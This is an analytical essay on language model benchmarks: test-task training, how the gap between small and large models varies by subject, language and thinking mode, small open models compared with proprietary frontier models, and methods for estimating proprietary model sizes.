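A more sceptical explanation is that newer models have been trained more heavily for the tests. The crudest form of this is contamination, where the training data includes the test questions themselves. Developers can also train on material that resembles a test without copying it, such as large sets of exam questions in the same format. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and left out post-trained models for this reason, but many developers now add such material during pretraining, so even base models may have been trained on it.

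Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this second practice "training on the test task" and do not consider it cheating. To correct for it, they trained every model, old and new, on the same task-related data before testing it.

Before this step, newer models scored higher on MMLU than older ones with the same pretraining compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that both groups followed the same scaling law afterward. MMLU scores also began to rise above chance at a much smaller scale, which fits the evidence that many small models know some of the answers but have not learned to use the multiple-choice format.

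This result applies to models trained with equal compute, not to models of equal size. The 70B Llama 3 took more than 11 times as much compute to train as the 65B Llama 1, so it should score higher even after equal preparation. Together, the two findings suggest that newer models scored higher on MMLU at a given size mainly because they were trained longer and had more practice with exam questions, and that more efficient learning contributed little. The experiment dates from 2024, so it doesn't cover recent models with thinking mode.

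Extra training on thousands of mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics as well as the format of a test. Older models given the same preparation as newer ones may therefore have caught up by gaining a real skill that the newer models already had, so the newer models' original advantage may have reflected that skill.

A later paper, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), prepares models without a separate training set. Each model trains on one randomly chosen example, then on the remaining questions through reinforcement learning, without seeing the answers. Before this preparation, models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, although both consist of math word problems. Afterward, the two rankings agreed much more closely. Some of the differences between models therefore came from how familiar each model was with a particular test.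 Comparing rankings does not measure how much of the gap between generations comes from familiarity.

Better training data can be hard to distinguish from test preparation. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that chooses training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. It scores a sample of web documents, then trains a classifier to extend the scores to billions of others. Even the top-ranked documents scored only about 0.5 for similarity to any question, where 1 means the closest possible match, so the method does not simply collect leaked questions. However, it can still raise scores on the chosen tests more than it raises general ability.

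Flat scores on recall tests are consistent with newer models reasoning better or with their only having practised more on similar questions, because neither would teach a model when an unrelated museum opened. Scores on tests that developers did not prepare for would be better evidence, and the Intelligence Index provides a little of it. Qwen3.5-4B scored 9 points higher on the index than its predecessor two months after Artificial Analysis had removed MMLU-Pro from it. Practice for MMLU-Pro alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, although Qwen could have prepared for other tests in the index.

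## Which subjects separate small from large models

Larger models score higher in nearly every subject, but the gain varies widely. Among Qwen3 models, the gap between small and large models is wider in professional law and medicine than in science and logical fallacies. The exact ranking of subjects is uncertain because it depends on how one measures the gap and because many subjects have too few questions for a precise result.

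### Three ways to measure a gap

Suppose a larger model raises accuracy from 50% to 70% in one subject and from 85% to 95% in another. In percentage points, the first gain is twice the second. But the larger model removes 40% of the errors in the first subject and 67% in the second. A third measure uses log-odds, which for a model with accuracy p are:

Log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds rise from 0 to 0.85 in the first subject and from 1.73 to 2.94 in the second, a gain of 1.21. The second subject therefore ranks higher on two of the three measures.

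Points measure how many more questions out of 100 the larger model gets right, and the share of errors removed measures how far its error rate falls relative to the smaller model's. Log-odds are the closest of the three to ability as defined in item response theory. In that theory, a given rise in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on easy and hard questions, if guessing plays no part and all questions separate models equally sharply.

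### Gaps on MMLU subjects

*Thinking Inertia* (2026), a paper on models that keep reasoning when users tell them not to, reports MMLU scores by subject for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, two dense models that differ in size by a factor of eight. The scores below appear to be from runs with thinking on.

| Subject | Questions | 4B | 32B | Points gained | Errors removed | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
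| Professional law | 1,534 | 44.5 | 64.7 | 20.2 | 36% | 0.83 |
| Prehistory | 324 | 75.6 | 92.0 | 16.4 | 67% | 1.31 |
| Philosophy | 311 | 67.8 | 79.7 | 11.9 | 37% | 0.62 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 61.2 | 73.0 | 11.8 | 30% | 0.54 |
| Moral disputes | 346 | 69.7 | 80.9 | 11.2 | 37% | 0.61 |
| Electrical engineering | 145 | 75.2 | 84.8 | 9.6 | 39% | 0.61 |
| Social sciences, all subjects | 3,077 | 82.8 | 90.2 | 7.4 | 43% | 0.65 |
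| Jurisprudence | 108 | 79.6 | 86.1 | 6.5 | 32% | 0.46 |
| World religions | 171 | 83.6 | 89.5 | 5.9 | 36% | 0.51 |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 84.0 | 87.7 | 3.7 | 23% | 0.31 |

Professional law has the widest gap in percentage points between the 4B and 32B models, but prehistory has the largest percentage reduction in errors and the largest gain in log-odds. In law, the 32B model makes 36% fewer errors than the 4B model, the same reduction as in world religions, where it gains only 6 points. Correcting for guessing doesn't change these percentage reductions, because it divides every error rate by the same factor. It does raise the log-odds gains, to 1.16 for law and 1.40 for prehistory, which narrows prehistory's lead.

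Many of the gaps are too uncertain to rank. The standard error is 1.8 points for professional law, 2.8 for prehistory, 4.7 for electrical engineering and 5.1 for jurisprudence. Even the 3.8-point difference between the gaps for law and prehistory, with law's the larger, is only slightly more than the standard error of that difference.

### Gaps over a wider range of sizes

*Encyclo-K* (2025) tests Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 235B parameters on questions that combine statements of knowledge. The 0.6B and 1.7B models average 16% and 18%, and their scores vary little between the main fields, so both are probably close to guessing. The 4B model is a more useful starting point for comparison. The table also includes its July 2025 update, Qwen3-4B-2507.

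| Field | 4B | 4B-2507 | 32B | 235B | Points gained, 4B to 235B | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 21.8 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 50.0 | 28.2 | 36% |
| Medicine | 22.8 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 48.9 | 26.1 | 34% |
| Law | 18.0 | 21.7 | 31.2 | 40.2 | 22.2 | 27% |
| Literature | 22.4 | 29.9 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 21.5 | 28% |
| Engineering | 25.1 | 36.0 | 40.4 | 44.4 | 19.3 | 26% |
| History | 20.9 | 29.2 | 32.7 | 37.9 | 17.1 | 22% |
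| Science | 26.3 | 38.1 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 15.1 | 21% |
| Agriculture | 17.9 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 28.6 | 10.7 | 13% |

The choice of measure hardly matters here because the 4B model scores similarly in every field, but the number of questions matters more. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 736 questions in medicine, 189 in law and 124 in economics, which would give these gaps standard errors of about 2.4, 4.5 and 5.8 points. The gap is clearly wider in medicine than in science. It is also wider in law than in science, but that difference could be due to chance.

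The updated 4B model helps separate the effect of size from that of training. The update raised its science score by 12 points, enough to match the 32B model from the original release, and in economics it nearly caught up with that model. Its law score rose by less than 4 points and stayed almost 10 points behind. Better training can apparently replace extra parameters much more in some fields than in others.

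AA-Omniscience covers six domains, but its published charts cannot show in which domains model size matters most. Artificial Analysis rescales the net scores within each domain, so the best model appears green and the worst red no matter how far apart their scores are.

The AA-Omniscience results show that models have different strengths. In the original tests by Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Outsiders cannot check these results in detail because Jackson and colleagues released only a tenth of the questions, about 14 per topic, which they warn is too few to compare domains.

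### Law and history

The 32B Qwen3 model scores 20 points higher than the 4B model on professional law but only 6.5 points higher on jurisprudence. Professional law consists mainly of bar-exam questions, which require knowledge of specific US rules, while jurisprudence draws more on general ideas that the 4B model has mostly learned already.

The effect of size is less clear when a model can read the law instead of recalling it. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) tested nine models on three legal benchmarks with five prompting methods. GPT-4o-mini came first with 47.2%, and Qwen3-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 3B active parameters, statistically tied with it at 46.5%. Nemotron-9B, which the paper calls the largest model by nominal parameter count, came last with 17.7%. The paper concludes that architecture and training matter more than size.

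That conclusion depends on counting only active parameters. If Qwen3-A3B is the 30B-A3B model, as its name suggests, the best open-weight model in the test has more than three times as many total parameters as the worst. The results still do not follow size closely, but they are weaker evidence against an effect of size than the paper suggests.

History questions also test different skills. *HistoryBankQA* (2025) asks about the dates, lengths and order of historical events. Four models with 7B to 9B parameters scored well below GPT-4o on almost all tasks, but Gemma-2-9B came close to it on structured problems such as comparing how long two events lasted. Once a model has the dates, comparing two durations takes only arithmetic, which a 9B model can do.

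This may be why the gap is fairly narrow for history on Encyclo-K but wide for prehistory on MMLU. A subject's name is a poor guide to how many obscure facts its questions require. The 32B model answers 92% of prehistory questions correctly on MMLU, but even the 235B model answers only 38% of history questions correctly on Encyclo-K.

### Engineering, mathematics and health

The gap between small and large models varies across branches of engineering. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) compared ten commercial models with six small open-weight ones in nine branches of water engineering. The commercial models' widest leads were 23 points in hydraulics and river dynamics and 22 in geotechnical engineering. In both branches, the lead was more than 40% of the small models' average accuracy, which must therefore have been below 58%. However, the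 commercial models' sizes are mostly secret, and the two groups also differ in training.

Mathematics scores depend most on size among small models. Qwen3.5's score on the HMMT mathematics competition, for example, jumps between 2B and 4B parameters. Above 4B, training seems to matter more. The Encyclo-K science results are consistent with this, although science is only a rough substitute for mathematics.

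In medicine, the gap between small and large models is wide on Encyclo-K, where the score still rises by 8 points between 32B and 235B parameters. Scores flatten much earlier on more familiar exam questions. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on a sample of MMLU-Pro, presumably its medical questions. In English with thinking mode off, accuracy rose from 35.8% with 1.7B parameters to 59.4% with 4B and 68.5% with 8B, but only to 70.1% with 14B. Wrong answer keys, which are common in MMLU's virology questions, make medical gaps look slightly narrower than they are.

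### What thinking mode changes

*Thinking Inertia* also tested the two Qwen3 models with thinking suppressed. The table uses the setting in which both models seem to have skipped reasoning on all or nearly all questions.

| Subject | Gap with thinking | Gap without | Effect of thinking on 4B | Effect of thinking on 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 20.2 | 13.3 | −1.7 | +5.2 |
| Prehistory | 16.4 | 17.6 | +4.9 | +3.7 |
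| Philosophy | 11.9 | 7.8 | −2.9 | +1.2 |
| Moral scenarios | 11.8 | 21.7 | +24.7 | +14.8 |
| Electrical engineering | 9.6 | 13.8 | +6.9 | +2.7 |
| Social sciences, all subjects | 7.4 | 11.0 | +5.9 | +2.3 |

The order of the subjects changes considerably when the models answer without thinking. Moral scenarios then has the widest gap between the two models, and professional law drops to fifth of the ten subjects. Each moral scenarios question requires judging two short stories at once, so writing out the steps helps both models, especially the smaller one.

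Thinking narrows the gap between the 4B and 32B models in eight of the ten subjects, all except professional law and philosophy. In law, the 32B model gains about 5 points from thinking, while the 4B model gains nothing. A plausible reason is that reasoning about a case helps only if the model has learned the relevant rule. The philosophy result is weaker because both models' changes are within the range of chance.

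### Whether subjects converge as models grow

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared groups of MMLU subjects and found that performance across the groups converges as compute increases. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. At each budget, they tried different splits of compute between model size and data, and used the best one. The largest budget is a tenth of the compute for Ai2's smallest Olmicro model.

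Held and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. They calculated how many bits a model needs to encode each byte of the right answer, where fewer is better. They then divided the loss on each group by the loss on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at the same compute F:

G(F) = loss on the group / loss on STEM = γ × F^Δβ

The constant γ sets the initial ratio. If Δβ is negative, the group improves faster than STEM as compute grows, and the ratio falls. The table shows how far each group's loss was above the STEM loss at the smallest and largest compute budgets.

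| Training data | Humanities | Social sciences | Miscellaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 29% to under 5% | 16% to under 5% | 19% to under 5% |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | 21% to 12% | 8% to 2% | 4% to 0 |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and rewritten text) | 21% to 4% | 9% to 0 | 8% to 0 |

The humanities group includes law and philosophy, and the miscellaneous group includes health and business. Larger models have more even losses across subjects because they improve most on the humanities, which is consistent with the 20-point gap between small and large models in professional law. In one example, the STEM loss falls by 36%, from 2.45 to 1.56, and the humanities loss falls by 49%, from 3.16 to 1.61.

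Held and colleagues attribute that example to Nemotron-CC, but the example's initial ratio of 1.29 matches their figure for CommonPile, so they may have mislabelled it. The direction is the same for both datasets.

Accuracy can also differ when loss is the same, because whether a model picks the right option depends on the probabilities of the wrong ones, which this loss doesn't include. Held and colleagues checked that loss predicts accuracy on MMLU as a whole, but a single subject, such as professional law, can differ from the average of its group.

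The trend may not continue at larger scales. The ratio in the example falls from 1.29 to 1.03 over a hundredfold increase in compute, so Δβ is about −0.05. If compute then roughly doubled, the formula would put the humanities loss below the STEM loss, because it has no term that makes the two losses level off at the same value.

### How well single subjects follow a curve

A curve that fits a whole test well can fit one of its subjects badly, because a subject has far fewer questions. MMLU, for example, has 100 questions on global facts, 100 on college chemistry, and 545 on high school psychology.

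A low R² could mean that models learn a subject irregularly. It could also arise because the test is short and the models' scores are all similar. Even if true accuracy followed a law perfectly, sampling error would limit the fit:

Highest expected R² = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of sampling error)

The table applies this to four invented cases in which the models' true scores are spread evenly over a range.

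| Questions | Range of true scores | Standard error of a score | Highest expected R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25–35% | 4.6 points | 0.28 |
| 100 | 25–40% | 4.7 points | 0.46 |
| 100 | 25–75% | 4.8 points | 0.90 |
| 545 | 25–75% | 2.1 points | 0.98 |

With 100 questions, sampling error alone can produce a poor fit if every model scores between chance and the mid or high 30s. A test of that length can still give an R² of 0.90 when the scores range widely. Testing the same models on several hundred more questions would help distinguish sampling error from irregular learning.

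Excluding runs that score less than 5 points above chance, as Krajewski and colleagues did for their main law, would help only partly. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses at random would still pass that filter about one time in seven.

### How often a field's facts recur

A model stores a fact only if it appears often enough in the training data, and some fields repeat their facts far more than others. Li examined this with 557 questions about places and institutions, measuring each one's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. Li then calculated the difference between the share of models that answered correctly and the share predicted from prominence.

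| Type of fact | Difference from prediction, in points |
|---|---|
| Founding years of journals | +20 |
| Founding years of universities | +12 |
| Founding years of museums | −10 |
| Founding years of sports clubs | −14 |
| Opening years of bridges | −22 |
| Founding years of places | −31 |

All six rows concern years, but they differ by up to 51 points. Li's explanation is that every reference to an article names its journal and gives a date. A town's founding year usually appears in one section of its Wikipedia page, and most other mentions of the town are about weather, sport or transport.

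The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a reference gives the year an article was published, not the year its journal began. But references often include a volume number too, and a model could use it to calculate the founding year. If a journal publishes one volume a year and volume 45 appeared in 1990, it began in 1946. Some of the advantage of journals might come from this calculation.

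An entity's prominence helps models recall names more than dates. For the least prominent entities, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time. For the most prominent, they gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year 47% of the time. Texts about a famous bridge, for example, often repeat its name but seldom mention when it opened.

Accuracy also varied with when an entity was founded. Models did best on entities founded between 1900 and 1950, with 40% correct, compared with 25% for those founded before 1800 and 26% for those founded since 2000. History exams about different periods could therefore give quite different results.

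Similar differences appear within computer science. Models recognised 44% of researchers in programming languages and 18% of those in computer architecture, although the architecture researchers had more citations on average. The two groups had only 43 and 32 researchers. Li suggests that tutorials, course materials and software documentation repeat names more often in some fields than in others, but has not measured this.

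Li's figures combine models of all sizes, so they do not directly show which facts separate small models from large ones. But models generally need to be larger to learn rarer facts, so an exam on widely repeated facts should separate 1B models from 4B models, and one on rare facts should separate 30B models from 300B models. This could help explain the wide gap in professional law, since Held and colleagues note that web datasets contain little sound legal text.

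### Recall and calculation in Japanese finance

The finance benchmark *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) helps show whether small models fail because they lack knowledge or because they calculate badly. It tested 12 models on 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams. The questions cover accounting, tax, financial planning and banking, and include multiple choice, essays and long calculations.

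For the nine open-weight models, the overall score correlated with total parameter count at r = 0.82, so size accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. With nine models, three of them from the Kimi family, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to above 0.9. Clear exceptions to the trend include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which outscored three models with about twice its parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8T parameters as Kimi K3 but scored 3.5 points higher after further post-training.

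Missing knowledge was the most common cause of failure overall, and pure calculation errors were rare. Models could often give the purpose of a legal provision but not list its requirements. Sugiura and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort the failures and checked 30 of its labels by hand. They agreed with 26, and all four disagreements were between missing knowledge and faulty reading or reasoning. The exact split between those two causes is therefore uncertain, but the low share of calculation errors looks more reliable.

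The results by exam support the same conclusion. The table compares Kimi K2.6, which has about 1T parameters, with Kimi K3. The last column shows how much maximum reasoning effort added over minimum effort, averaged over the four open-weight models with both settings.

| Exam | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K3 | Difference | Gain from more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial planning | 42.1 | 81.0 | 38.9 | 3.4 |
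| Public accountant | 54.5 | 78.9 | 24.4 | 7.8 |
| Tax accountant | 25.2 | 48.3 | 23.1 | 3.0 |
| Zensho bookkeeping | 73.7 | 92.9 | 19.2 | 8.1 |
| Bank counter services | 74.8 | 85.9 | 11.1 | 0.3 |
| Nissho bookkeeping | 84.6 | 92.6 | 8.0 | 8.8 |

More reasoning helped most on the two bookkeeping exams, where most answers are computed amounts, but these exams have only 24 and 33 questions. More reasoning added little in financial planning and tax, which depend on Japanese rules for pensions, insurance and inheritance. Kimi K3, the larger Kimi model, had its biggest lead in financial planning. It is also newer, so its lead does not come from size alone.

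When Sugiura and colleagues let the models use a terminal and the web, the gap between the best and worst open-weight models fell from 32.5 points to 18.2. Four models they examined in detail searched the web in 56–66% of tasks and ran calculations in only 9–28%. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from facts that weaker models can look up. Models also seem to differ in how well they choose what to look up and apply what they find, since a gap of 18 points remained.

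Some low scores reflect missing answers rather than weak knowledge or arithmetic. Five of the open-weight models sometimes reasoned until they reached the output limit and never gave an answer. This probably affects comparisons by size, because several of the five are smaller "Flash" models.

### The language and country of the exam

The accuracy gap between small and large models on the same questions can be wide in one language and absent in another. The scores on the MMLU-Pro sample in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* are consistent with a test of 187 questions per language.

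| Language | 4B | 14B | Gain | 4B, thinking | 14B, thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.4 | 70.1 | 10.7 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 9.6 |
| Chinese | 54.5 | 65.8 | 11.2 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 7.5 |
| German | 49.7 | 66.3 | 16.6 | 60.4 | 71.7 | 11.2 |
| Korean | 38.0 | 59.4 | 21.4 | 49.7 | 65.8 | 16.0 |
| Swahili | 11.2 | 24.1 | 12.8 | 15.5 | 42.8 | 27.3 |
| Yoruba | 13.4 | 11.2 | −2.1 | 13.4 | 16.0 | 2.7 |

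Each gain has a standard error of about 3 to 5 points, so the difference between German and English could be chance. With thinking, the difference between Swahili and Yoruba is much too large to be chance. In Yoruba, both models score near the 10% expected from guessing. In Swahili, the 4B model is also near chance, but the 14B model has learned enough Swahili to use its knowledge.

These results fit the S-shaped curve along which accuracy rises with model size. In English the 4B model is on the upper part of the curve, where extra size adds less. In Korean it is on the steep part, and in Yoruba both models are on the flat part at the bottom. A test that averages many languages can therefore show a wider gap between the two models than the English version, as MMLU-ProX does for Qwen3.5, or a narrower one if it includes many languages in which both models score poorly.

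*HistoryBankQA* reports similar results for history. GPT-4o scored about the same across widely used languages, while the scores of the 7B to 9B models varied more. Llama-3-8B often scored below 10% on the harder tasks in Bengali and Hindi.

Even varieties of one language can separate models by size. Held and colleagues measured their models' loss on written English from different countries, relative to US English. As compute increased, the gap narrowed for Canada, stayed about the same for Singapore and widened for Sri Lanka and Nigeria. Across ten varieties, loss improved faster for countries with more English speakers online, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84.

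Held and colleagues then varied model size and training data separately. Larger models trained on the same number of tokens showed the same shifts between countries, whereas training a 40M-parameter model on more tokens improved all varieties equally. This is some of the clearest evidence that parameter count itself changes which kinds of text a model handles well, although the study used tiny models and measured loss on ordinary text.

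The country a model comes from can matter as much as its size. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) uses questions based on China's imperial examinations. Qwen3's score rises from about 11 with 14B parameters to 13 with 32B and 20 with 235B. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scores about 10, slightly below the 14B Qwen3 model, even though it matches Qwen3-30B on MMLU-Pro. Alibaba probably trained Qwen3 on much more Chinese text, so even a small Qwen3 model may have learned facts that were rare in the larger American model's training data.

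## Small open models against proprietary frontier models

Open-weight models with fewer than 40B parameters now come close to the best proprietary models on multiple-choice exams, but they recall far fewer facts. The table compares percentages of correct answers. Its last column gives the gap in log-odds, because points are harder to gain near a test's ceiling.

| Test | Small open model | Proprietary model | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
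|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3.5-9B, 82.5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 90.1 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen3.8 27B, 90.5 | GPT-6 Astra, 96.3 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Qwen3.8 27B, 33.9 | Claude Fable 5, 53 | 19 | 0.8 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy, first version | Qwen3.5-9B, 14.7 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67.2 | 52.5 | 2.5 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy, version 1.1 | Qwen3.8 27B, 17.3 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68 | 51 | 2.3 |

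Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-checked questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B in August 2026, and the model's scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5.1 on the first version of AA-Omniscience in September, and Artificial Analysis lists the model at 68% on version 1.1. Qwen tested its own 9B model on MMLU-Pro, so the MMLU-Pro row mixes results from two evaluators.

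The 9B model trails Gemini 3 Pro Preview by less than 8 points on MMLU-Pro, but it trails Fable 5.1 by more than 52 points on AA-Omniscience, which tests recall. The ceiling on MMLU-Pro scores explains only part of this difference, because the AA-Omniscience gap is still nearly four times as wide as the MMLU-Pro gap in log-odds. The 5.8-point gap on GPQA Diamond equals 11 or 12 questions, a little more than twice the standard error.

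Some of the recall gap comes from how readily the models answer. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions on the first version. Qwen3.8 27B has a hallucination rate of 28.6% on version 1.1, so it declined or only partly answered about 59% of the questions, and it may have known some of those answers. But more guessing would probably close little of the gap, since Qwen3.5-9B guessed much more freely, with a hallucination rate of 82%, and still got only 14.7% right.

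Proprietary scores can also combine two models. When Fable 5 refuses a request, Anthropic's service sometimes passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in June that this happened on 9% of the questions in both AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam. The effect can be much larger in sensitive subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions, and below 60% when it counted refusals as failures. An open-weight model run from downloaded weights has no such substitute.

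### Composite indexes with agent work

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also covers agent work, in which a model uses tools to complete a task in many steps. The small model Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the index in August 2026, about 13 points below the 64.9 that Fable 5, a leading proprietary model, scored in June on a different release of version 4.

Qwen3.8 27B scores 20 on version 5.0.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists OpenAI's model at 57, apparently also on version 5, a gap of 37 points. The newest leaders are probably further ahead, because GPT-6.2 Astra, which replaced GPT-6 Astra, entered the index in second place in November.

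The two scores are for the same Qwen3.8 27B weights on different sets of tests. According to the vendor Qubrid, version 4.1.1 had nine parts, including GPQA Diamond, on which the model scores 90.5%. Artificial Analysis also lists nine parts for version 5.0.2, five of which test agent work: office projects, business software, two sets of terminal tasks and changes to open-source code. Three of the older tests have harder replacements.

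| Subject | Older test | Qwen3.8 27B | Newer test | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.8% | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 5.6% |
| Expert questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 33.9% | HLE-Diamond | 15.3% |
| Research physics | CritPt | 5.4% | CritPt v2, hard subset | 4.0% |

The 27B model completed four-fifths of the terminal tasks in the older set but about one in 18 in the newer one, so the 80% score evidently does not hold for such work in general. The newer set also separates models that scored similarly on the older one, much as AA-Omniscience does for knowledge.

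It is less clear that size explains these differences, because the ranking of open models under 40B does not follow parameter count. The table combines the Qwen3.8 27B scores with those in an Artificial Analysis article on MiniCPM5-15B (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Intelligence Index | AA-Omniscience net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27B | 20 | −6 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | 36B | 14 | −11 |
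| MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B | 15B | 11 | −2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30B | 6 | – |

MiniCPM5-15B uses 2.77B parameters per token and scores 11, the median for open models between 4B and 40B. It beats Meta's Muse Glimmer, which uses about 11 times as many parameters per token. MiniCPM5-15B comes from OpenBMB, a laboratory founded by Tsinghua University's language group and ModelBest, a company whose researchers helped propose the Densing Law.

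Artificial Analysis calls knowledge a relative strength of MiniCPM5-15B because its net score is higher than that of Qwen3.8 27B. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so a higher score does not show that the smaller model knows more. Qwen3.8 27B answered 17.3% of the questions correctly and about 23.7% incorrectly, for a net score of −6. A model with 10% correct and 12% incorrect would score −2 while recalling far fewer facts. The difference between −6 and −2 is also small compared with the score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on version 1.1.

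Without thinking, Qwen3.8 27B scores 10 on version 5 of the index, half of what it scores with thinking. At its highest effort, the model wrote 128 million tokens over the index and took an average of 28 minutes per task, compared with 16 minutes for similar models. Alibaba has since released a successor, Qwen4 35B A3B.

### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models can be large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8T parameters, about 100 times as many as Qwen3.8 27B. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights alone would take up about 1,400 GB of memory, while the 27B model's would take up about 13.5 GB, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card.

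In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the delay for the largest open models. For each one, he looked for the first public proprietary model with an equal or higher score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The delay is the number of days between the proprietary model's release and the open model's.

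On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, has 1.1T parameters and scored 323, which put it 177 days behind the frontier. Several earlier open flagship models also lagged by two to six months when their weights were released, including Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days).

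The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind 29 days later. The lag also changes in jumps because it depends on when proprietary models came out. Ergo scores only 14 points lower than Kimi, but this matches it to Fable 5 instead of Fable 5.1, which adds 84 days to its lag. Proprietary developers may have had models at these levels before they released them, which would make the true lag longer.

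Small open models take longer than the largest open models to match earlier frontier scores. The best model scored 50 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026, and Qwen3.8 27B reached 52 in August, which suggests a delay of about seven months. The estimate is rough because the tests changed somewhat between versions 4.0 and 4.1.1, and the January leader may already have been out for some time.

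The team behind the coding agent Cline, quoted by Qubrid, called this the first time a local model had reached frontier capability. It had reached the level of January's frontier models, but August's leading models were well ahead. It still improved remarkably on the earlier Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size and scored 38 on the index.

Small open models have caught up much more slowly on factual recall. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, correctly answered 39% of the questions in the first version of AA-Omniscience. A year later, Qwen3.8 27B scored 17.3% on version 1.1. The newer questions are somewhat harder, but probably not hard enough to explain a difference of more than 20 points. A user who replaces a year-old proprietary model with a small open one can therefore get better results on many reasoning tasks but lose much of the factual knowledge.

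### Why a score does not reveal a proprietary model's size

Estimating the sizes of proprietary models by extrapolating from open models' MMLU-Pro scores gives absurd results. Between 27B and 397B parameters, Qwen3.5 gains about 0.44 points each time the parameter count doubles. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 2.3 points more than the 397B model, so on the same curve it would need 5.3 more doublings, or about 15T parameters. If it had scored one point lower, the estimate would be only about 3T.

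The calculation also assumes that Google's models score the same as Alibaba's at each size. On tests that involve reasoning, scores for models of equal size vary widely between developers and from year to year. The number of active parameters, the amount of thinking and any fallback model are also unknown. Researchers have therefore looked for other signs of size in a model's speed, price, recall of obscure facts and memory of famous texts.

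### Speed and price

To generate each token for a single user, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. Suppose a dense 200B model stores each parameter in one byte, and its chips together read 20,000 GB a second. They can read the whole model 100 times a second, which limits them to 100 tokens a second. A dense model eight times as large would be limited to 12.5 tokens a second on the same chips and would cost more to run.

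*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used this relation to estimate the size of GPT-4o. Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, started from GPT-4, which he put at 1.8T parameters. OpenAI served GPT-4 Turbo at no more than about 55 tokens a second for $30 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10.

Erdil used Epoch's cost model to estimate how fast and cheaply H200 chips, rented at $3 an hour each, could run smaller versions of GPT-4. After allowing for a profit margin, he found that a model about an eighth of GPT-4's size matched GPT-4o's speed and price. He therefore put GPT-4o at about 200B parameters, but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. He guessed about 400B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower, at about 60 tokens a second, and cost $15 per million output tokens.

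The starting point is uncertain because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size when it released the model. Speed also depends more on active parameters than on total parameters. When serving one user, the chips read 17B parameters per token for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 27B for the dense 27B model, so the 397B model could be faster despite being nearly 15 times as large.

Prices can be even more misleading about model size. Alibaba charges $3.00 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8 27B, while Willison gives a price of $0.27 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, which has 304B parameters. The Qwen model costs about 11 times as much despite having about an eleventh of the parameters.

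### Recall probes

Li's method starts from the 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, on which open models gain 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in total parameters. Turning the fitted line around gives an estimated size from accuracy A, in percent:

Parameters in billions = 10^((A − 24.2) / 15.9)

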